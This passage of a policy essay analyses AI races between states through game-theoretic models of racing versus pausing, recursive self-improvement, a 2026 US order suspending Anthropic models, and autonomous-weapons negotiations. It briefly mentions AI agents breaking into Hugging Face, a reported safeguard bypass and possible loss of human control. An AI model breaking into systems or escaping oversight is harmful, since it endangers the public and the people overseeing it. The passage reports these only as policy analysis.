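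If AI gives nobody an advantage of that kind, no state can win the race once and for all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare it with economic growth, where countries keep competing. A state that fell behind would be weaker for a time, but it could still join with others to resist the leader, and it might catch up later. A state that restrained AI would then lose some influence and income, and its government could weigh that loss against safety as it does in other industries.

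Whether a six-month lead could be decisive depends on how quickly a state can turn a better model into power. Suppose a state uses a new model to design a much better missile defence, but needs two years to build the factories and equipment. A rival six months behind would have an equally capable model eighteen months before the defence is ready, and could use that time to copy the defence or look for a way round it. This delay is one reason to doubt, as Bauschard does, that a small advantage in models would bring military domination.

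Hacking is the main exception. A state can use software as soon as it works, so even a short lead has value, and the leader can use that time to strengthen its defences. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies in April 2026 so that they could strengthen their systems first, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Restricting a release in this way doesn't give up the lead, because the most capable model stays under American control while others prepare.

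### When AI speeds up AI research

A short lead would be worth much more if better AI made AI research faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a set of feedback loops. The outcome depends on how strongly each step in a loop responds to the one before it, which economists call its *elasticity*.

As an invented example, suppose that a 10 percent improvement in AI raises research output by 5 percent, which improves AI by another 4 percent. The two elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4, so each round adds 40 percent of what the previous round added (10, then 4, then 1.6), and the total levels off at just under 17 percent. If the product were 1.2, each round would add more than the last (10, then 12, then 14.4), and progress would keep accelerating without a further outside push.

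In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough for such self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow from broad progress, because AI might become very good at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. A state could then be far ahead on those benchmarks but gain little economic or military power from it.

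Governments might not notice when the feedback becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number used for epidemics to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one generation of models to the next. A developer could pass this point before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be fast below it, so a jump in test scores is an unreliable warning. A government would learn more from companies' internal data, such as how long each development cycle takes and how much of one model's improvement carries over to the next.

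A simple case shows why the lead would then matter more. Suppose the leader's research triples in speed when it reaches a certain level of capability, and the rival's does too when it reaches the same level six months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken eighteen months at the old speed. The rival is still six months behind, but the difference between the two countries' models is three times as large as before the speedup. If the leader had halted for three months beforehand, it would be ahead by only nine months' worth of progress at the old speed. If it had halted for more than six months, the rival would have reached the faster stage first.

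Amodei also fears that, at this stage, people could lose the ability to understand and control the systems. The reasons to hurry and the reasons to slow down would therefore grow stronger together. As long as the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues holds, the United States could probably lose a month or two without giving up anything decisive. If the feedback became self-sustaining, the same delay could do the country far more harm, and so could an accident caused by haste.

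### States that regulate but build no frontier models

A state without frontier developers has no lead to lose by regulating frontier AI. It may still slow the growth of a domestic industry if its rules also burden start-ups, as the fall in European venture deals after the GDPR suggests. Its more immediate weakness is that another government can cut off the models its companies and public services use.

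On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5, a version without some of those safeguards, was available only to approved users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

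The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. It thought the flaw was minor and objected that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. The US government eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, Ghaffary and Eastland report for Bloomberg in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Fable 5 then returned to general use, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to vetted American organisations, News Anyway reports. Foreign organisations therefore still lacked the more powerful version after the dispute ended.

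The suspension did limited damage. It lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. There is also no evidence that Washington meant to pressure allies. But the suspension showed that the US government could withdraw a model from the whole world within hours, even though it has no general law for regulating frontier AI. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* points out that American export controls had previously focused on chips and tools, not access to AI itself. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the order raised legal questions about using export controls this way. They add that OpenAI, also under pressure from the administration, first offered its new GPT-5.6 model only to partners the administration had approved.

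Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the suspension had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. He also pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. Britain has no law on frontier models and the EU has the strictest one, but users in both lost access at the same moment, so light regulation had not made Britain any less dependent.

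Open-weight models offer some protection, which is why the Australian parliamentary committee wants to support their use. A state that lost access to the best American models could switch to open ones about half a year behind, and perhaps save money. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs $46 to run with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models it compared. But the best open models come from China, whose companies could stop publishing them. And if AI research accelerates, a model half a year behind could be much less capable than the best one.

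### Markets and machines as sources of power

States without frontier developers can also put pressure on those that have them. The EU can shut a developer's model out of its large market. The Netherlands has influence because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that relies partly on the small number of companies making advanced chips, since this makes new chips easier to track. The United States and China would govern the agreement at first, but Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join them.

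This kind of power works much more slowly than a suspension of access. If the Netherlands stopped delivering machines, existing data centres would keep running, and the shortage of new chips would grow over several years. A ban on sales in the EU would take effect sooner, but European businesses would lose the model too. Carrying out either threat would hurt the state that made it, so these threats are more useful for getting into negotiations than for responding to a sudden cut-off.

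Few states have a huge market or an essential supplier. A middle-sized country with neither can prepare for a cut-off by using models from several developers and keeping enough computing power at home to run an open model. Weakening its safety rules would do little to help, because a foreign government would still decide whether to cut it off.

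## When does game theory say that a state gains by holding back?

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. To apply it to AI, researchers treat each state as a player with a few options. For every combination of options, they give each player a *payoff*, a number for how good the result would be for that player. They then look for an *equilibrium*, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice, though the result can be bad for everybody.

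*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of this kind, in which competing teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. The risk of disaster depends on the teams' research ability, their hostility to one another and what they know, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Surprisingly, teams that know a lot about a rival's progress take less care. But a catastrophe in the model cannot be worse than total defeat, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out. A team that sees extinction as no worse than losing will take large risks to win.

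### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Abraham and her co-authors at RAND, an American research organisation, set no upper limit on the loss from the catastrophe. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but if either country accelerates, both bear a shared loss.

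In an invented example, AGI is worth 10 to the country that develops it first and 2 to the other. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance. The table gives one country's average payoff for a small and a large shared cost.

| Shared cost | Neither accelerates | It accelerates alone | It holds back alone | Both accelerate |
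|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | 6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 4 (trust game) | 6 | 4.4 | −0.4 | 2 |

If the shared cost is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. If the shared cost is 4, the game is a trust game, also called a stag hunt. A country now does better by holding back if its rival does (6 instead of 4.4). This game has two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both accelerate.

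The game changes when the shared loss equals the extra chance of being first times the extra value of being first. In the example, this is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4.

Diplomats would need different agreements for the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country wants to break its promise even if it is sure the other will keep theirs, so an agreement needs penalties or rewards large enough to make keeping the promise the better choice. In a trust game, each country wants to keep its promise as long as it expects the other to do so, so reliable information about the rival may be enough.

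In this model, a larger shared cost never makes it worthwhile to hold back *alone*. When the rival accelerates, a country loses 2.4 by holding back in both rows of the table, and it would lose the same amount however large the shared cost was. This is because one accelerating country already brings about the whole cost, so the other country's caution prevents nothing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies would change if two hurried projects were more dangerous than one.

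### Which game describes AI?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues for the trust game from premises that supporters of racing accept. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care above all about survival, the paper argues, a race increases the danger of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. A state should then prefer mutual restraint to a race it might win. The argument is weaker for a government that thinks defeat would also end its state, because it would have to weigh how much racing reduces the danger of defeat against how much it increases the other dangers.

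Some leaders of AI companies describe preferences that fit the trust game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*, along with Amodei's warning that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Such statements are easy to make, and the two men were speaking for companies, not governments. Still, the preferences they described differ from those in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player would want to keep going even if everyone else stopped.

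Which game applies depends on risks and rewards that can be estimated but not observed. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom and see how the result changes. The United States and China may also estimate the risk differently, so that one sees a trust game and the other sees a prisoner's dilemma.

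### Choosing more than once

Countries can revise their AI policies, so the RAND researchers also model a race with many rounds. In each round, AGI has some chance of arriving and ending the game. Until then, both countries gain something from ordinary progress in AI.

Countries can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Each country might hold back until the other accelerates, then accelerate for good, a strategy that game theorists call a *grim trigger*. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this threat works as long as each country earns more from ordinary AI when both hold back than when both accelerate. If AGI seems close, however, a country may expect to win before the punishment hurts. The threat also fails if the other country cannot detect the acceleration.

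Now suppose each country has to choose one pace and keep to it until AGI arrives. With the shared cost of 1 from the table, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1.4 when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round, mutual restraint is stable only if a country earns at least 0.16 more per round from ordinary AI at the baseline pace than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 1.4. This condition is hard to meet because a country that accelerates would normally earn more from ordinary AI. It might hold if rushed products caused accidents and customers turned away from them.

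In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) presents a second RAND model, which adds cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. Root concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation against the technology's spread.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues designed their model for the moratorium itself, and it gives exact conditions under which a state would choose to pause out of self-interest. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, and the paper has not yet undergone peer review. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses. The result depends on five quantities:

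- *Safety (s)* is the chance that the winner keeps its system under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.
- *Capability gap (Δ)* is the size of the leader's advantage, which is 0 if the states are level.
- *Uncertainty (σ)* determines how much luck affects who wins.
- *Winner's advantage (W)* runs from 0, where the loser is as well off as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
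- *Cost of catastrophe (C)* compares the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence with the value of a safe win, which counts as 1.

A state's expected payoff is:

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

Here s is the state's own safety and s′ is its rival's. The first bracket is the state's average payoff if it wins, which may bring a safe victory or a catastrophe. The second is its average payoff if the rival wins, in which case the state either gets the loser's payoff or suffers the rival's catastrophe.

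If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains as much speed as it gives up in safety, as if its capability had increased by 0.15.

When two states are level, with uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win if both pause. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82 percent of the time. Racing raises its chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points, to 69.5 percent, and its chance of causing a catastrophe from zero to 12.3 percent. The state is therefore better off pausing if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good (19.5 divided by 12.3).

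Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. If both states race, each has a 42.5 percent chance of a safe win, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one state pauses alone, its chance of a safe win falls to 18.2 percent, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 12.3 percent. The state loses 24.3 percentage points of its chance of a safe win to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 2.74 points, so pausing benefits it only if a catastrophe would be more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

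Setting the payoffs from racing and pausing equal gives the general thresholds. In the table, L is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and B is (1 − s)/σ, which equals 1.5 here. A state pauses if C is at least the number shown.

| Who is deciding | Formula | Level states | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − L) − 1 | 1.59 | −0.38 |
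| Leader, if the follower races | [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − L) − 1 | 8.86 | 1.35 |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1 | 1.59 | 3.56 |
| Follower, if the leader races | [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1 | 8.86 | 16.38 |

A negative threshold means that the state would pause even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing. Together, the thresholds produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call "worlds":

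- *Preemption:* Both states race, and no other outcome is stable. This happens below 1.59 if the states are level, and below 1.35 with a gap of 0.2.
- *Trust:* Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. For level states, this covers the whole range from 1.59 to 8.86.
- *Subversion:* The leader pauses and the follower races. With a gap of 0.2, this happens between 1.35 and 3.56.
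- *Safe Harmony:* Both pause, and no other outcome is stable. This happens above 8.86 for level states, and above 3.56 with the gap.

Subversion means that unequal restraint can be an equilibrium. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's advantage is larger than the 0.15 that the follower gains by racing, so a leader that pauses still wins 62 percent of the time. Pausing also reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 5.7 percent. If the leader pauses, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Neither state would change its policy alone, even after perfectly honest negotiations.

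A clear leader can therefore benefit from restraint even if its rival promises nothing. But the gap in the model is not in units of time, so one cannot enter a measured American lead of several months into the formula.

### How far to trust the thresholds

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the loser kept 30 percent of the winner's benefits (W = 0.7), the thresholds for level states would fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. If uncertainty were 0.2 instead of 0.1, they would fall to 0.76 and 2.16, because giving up safety would have less effect on who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe uncertainty partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula one of the two states always builds it.

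They base the 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers, but mention that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. With a 5 percent risk, level states need a cost of 2.93 to make a mutual pause stable, and 5.16 to make pausing alone worthwhile. The smaller danger makes pausing alone easier to justify because the model ties speed to danger, so a state that gives up 5 points of safety instead of 15 gains only a third as much speed. If racing were as fast as before but carried only a 5 percent risk, the thresholds would be 6.8 and 32. Anyone who uses the model therefore has to estimate both how dangerous superintelligence is and how much speed a state gains by cutting safety.

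A bigger problem is that "pausing" in this model is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. A state that pauses alone still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and its pause makes the world safer only because of this chance. If it had no chance, the racer would certainly win, the danger would stay at 15 percent, and pausing alone would never benefit a state, however terrible the catastrophe. The RAND model leads to the same conclusion.

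A real moratorium would leave both states with today's situation instead of an even chance of a safe win. If a government values today's situation at half of a safe win, and a state that cheats is sure to succeed, the moratorium is stable when a catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as a win is good. If the government considers today's situation no better than losing, the catastrophe must be more than 5.7 times as bad. A government content with its present position therefore has much less reason to cheat than one that expects to decline.

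The model also assumes that both sides agree on how much harm a catastrophe would do. Suppose two level states know each other's views, and one puts the harm at 3 while the other puts it at 1. The sceptical state races whatever its rival does, because 1 is below 1.59. The worried state would have joined a mutual pause, but it races too, because 3 is far below the 8.86 at which it would pause alone. A state that thinks the danger is small can thus draw a more worried rival into the race. Scientific evidence that both governments accept would help more than evidence that persuades only one.

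Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite open letters by researchers, polls (in one, 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity), President Biden's 2023 executive order and the new AI safety institutes. These show concern, but not how a government weighs a catastrophe against winning. Trump has since replaced Biden's order, so official concern can also fall. The incidents of 2026 are probably better evidence for their claim, although the paper came out before the attack on Hugging Face.

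The paper acknowledges two further limitations of its model, which includes only two states and has them choose only once. More competitors would probably make a pause harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI laboratories and sets the strength of competition so that three laboratories choose a research share of 50 percent. With the same settings, two laboratories choose 11 percent, while four or five choose the model's maximum of 95 percent. Cooperation between the United States and China would therefore become more fragile if a third state caught up.

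In the same model, laboratories race both because each wants to win the prize and because each ignores the harm its research might do to the others. If speed no longer affected who won, the three laboratories' research share would fall from 50 to 0.33 percent. If speed still affected who won but each laboratory took the whole danger into account, the share would fall only to 3.1 percent. A plan to share the benefits of advanced AI might therefore slow a race more than a rule that makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

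### Racing, pacing and three levels of risk

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop the assumption of a single choice in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two companies can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company's capability stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

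*Racing* means always developing at full speed. *Pacing* broadly means that the leader develops only as fast as safety research allows and lets its rival catch up, then both keep to that speed. Whether the companies race or pace depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the extra growth in profits from racing.

In one of the paper's examples, safety research advances at half of full speed. A company's profit grows at a rate of 2 as its own capability rises at full speed, and shrinks at a rate of 1 as its rival's does. If both companies race instead of pacing, each one's capability grows faster by half of full speed, so its profit grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. A company that speeds up while its rival's speed stays the same adds 0.5 × 2, or 1, to its profit growth. These two numbers separate three regions of risk:

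- *Below 0.5:* Racing is an equilibrium, and the companies cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- *From 0.5 to 1:* Both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- *Above 1:* Pacing is an equilibrium, but permanent racing by both companies is not.

(The risk here is a constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as attractive as it is under the actual risk, which may rise as capability moves further ahead of safety.)

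The middle region works like a trust game. The companies earn more if both slow down, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In the paper's example with a risk of 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced, which is enough to keep the race going.

Below 0.5, both companies prefer racing to pacing, so they do not face a prisoner's dilemma. The public might still lose a great deal, since the model counts only the companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took wider losses into account. Government rules could have this effect by making companies bear more of the harm.

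Faster safety research also favours pacing. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the two boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing would then bring little extra growth. But even very fast safety research would not rule out a race if the risk were low enough.

The opportunity to pace can also disappear. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the companies race even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause and the companies would have to give up growth for a long time before safety caught up. Racing now and planning to slow down later could therefore leave the companies with no reason to slow down.

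### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn about their progress late. Suppose two companies have agreed to go at half speed, and each sees the other's models only when they are released, six months after development. One company secretly switches to full speed. When its rival notices six months later and also switches to full speed, the cheater has a lead worth three months of full-speed work. It keeps this lead because both companies now develop equally fast.

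Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, pacing fails whatever the delay, and when it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. In between, pacing works only up to a maximum delay, which can rise steeply with the risk. With the profit figures from the example above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant rate of disaster whenever capability is ahead of safety, the maximum delay is about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6. Companies that consider the danger moderate therefore need to see each other's progress much sooner than companies that consider it severe.

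For this reason, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators like those in Amodei's plan. In the model, such evaluators are useful mainly because they let a rival respond before the cheater has benefited.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing more about a rival makes teams less careful, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. Their teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, and the rival can't respond later. In the newer model, a company can see that its rival has sped up and do the same. The usefulness of transparency therefore depends on whether companies learn what a rival is doing in time to respond.

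More transparency does not always help, even when companies can respond. In the earlier model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never start again, and it does not know whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If trust is low, both companies race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, rational companies very rarely race for ever. With moderate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. In that case, faster detection can make things worse at first, because each company prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. Partial transparency could therefore disappoint two governments that moderately distrust each other, if each used it to wait for the other to stop.

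Both papers model companies, and they suggest only in footnotes that the results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A government has more reason than a company to care about its citizens' lives, which would favour pacing. But it may also care about military dominance, which could make a lead worth more than it is in the papers' profit formulas. The problem of hidden progress is probably worse between states. A company eventually has to release a model to earn money from it, but an army can use one in secret for years. A rival government that waited for a public release might never find out that it had fallen behind.

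## What happens when only some states restrain military AI?

Civilian AI laws barely affect armed forces. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, though the Act does apply if the police later use a system built for the army. Neither China's rules on public AI services nor California's law on frontier developers limits what soldiers may do with a model. A state with strict civilian rules may therefore have no statute on what its army can automate. The remaining limits come from the law of war, governments' own military policies and agreements between states.

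Most negotiations concern *autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a drone is not autonomous if a remote pilot chooses the target and decides to strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. Existing law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Governments disagree about whether these general duties are enough.

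### Four governments on human control

US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet this standard by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on, without approving each attack. According to a summary by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the same department), a weapon must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military version of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

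The Pentagon expects to automate more of its targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished doctrine on choosing targets, approved in April 2026 and obtained by Bloomberg. At present a human initiates each action, but the doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors them. It also says that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing current systems and the doctrine also covers future ones.

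The United States has taken other steps in the same direction. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. Oliverio's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, meant to help the armed forces buy new technology faster. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

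Some senators want firmer limits. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate defence bill that would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, a term the bill does not define. The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law, so that a future defence secretary could not simply drop them.

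China uses a much narrower definition. In a 2022 working paper for the UN-backed talks in Geneva, it called an autonomous weapon "unacceptable" if it is lethal, operates without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and changes its own behaviour by learning. A weapon has to meet all five conditions, so a drone that its operator can recall would not count. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so China could accept a ban on this category without giving up much.

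Russia has argued in its working papers for the talks that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose how to keep weapons under human control. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. All four governments can therefore say they support human control. But they could disagree about whether humans control a particular weapon, such as a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds while an operator watches and can call it off.

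### The Geneva negotiations

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they instructed a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026, "without prejudging its nature" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs [UNODA], 2025). The experts could therefore discuss what the rules might contain without settling whether they would be legally binding.

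The number of states in favour of moving on to negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 in a week during the experts' first session of 2026, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The experts' Dutch chair told a United Nations meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the Dutch foreign minister called this an important step towards regulation.

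The member states then had to decide at a Review Conference in November what to do with the text. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted to finish within one year, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

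Russia blocked the agenda of the UN talks on autonomous weapons on the first day, 16 November, because it objected to the role of observers such as the EU and campaign groups. In The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, campaigners suggest that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. No other state backed Russia's demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the consensus rule allowed Russia to block the agenda alone.

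The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). States agreed for the first time to develop an instrument, but the governments least willing to accept limits can still block a binding one in 2028.

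### Three years of UN votes

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions are not binding. The Assembly votes twice on each disarmament resolution, first in a committee of all members and then in a full session, usually in December. The table gives the number of states for, against and abstaining in the votes on autonomous weapons.

| Year | Committee vote | Full session | Against in the last vote shown |
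|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The committee tallies for 2024 and 2025 come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full-session tallies come from the United Nations for 2024 and from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for 2025. Support rose by seven between the last two committee votes, though comparing the latest committee vote with the previous full session would wrongly suggest that it fell by one. The text also became more ambitious. In 2025 states asked the experts to finish their work "with a view to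 future negotiations", and in 2026 they called for negotiations.

The most important change is that the United States, which was not among the three opponents in 2024, opposed the resolutions of 2025 and 2026. China abstained in both years. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes China's position as carefully cultivated ambiguity. Excélsior reports that China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. This lets it side with the majority without accepting a deadline.

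Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW so that no single state could block it. But if the United States, Russia and China stayed out, the treaty would not cover three of the states whose weapons matter most, and each member would have to decide whether to keep its limits when facing an opponent that had none.

### Voluntary declarations

Governments have also tried promises without legal force. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by late 2024. They promised, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia did not join. The declaration has no inspections or penalties, so it mostly helps governments that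 already want to be careful agree on how to do so.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support among the major powers. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, both declined to sign a set of 20 principles. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present agreed to them, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

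### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. It is a political statement, not a treaty, and it includes no way to verify compliance. It also covers only the final decision, so AI could still analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response, and a mistake at that stage could mislead the person who decides.

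A UN vote in December 2025 showed how sensitive a broader commitment is. The General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. Russia joined the United States, Britain and France in voting against the resolution. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and the resolution also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, so a vote against it doesn't prove that a state wants machines to launch nuclear weapons.

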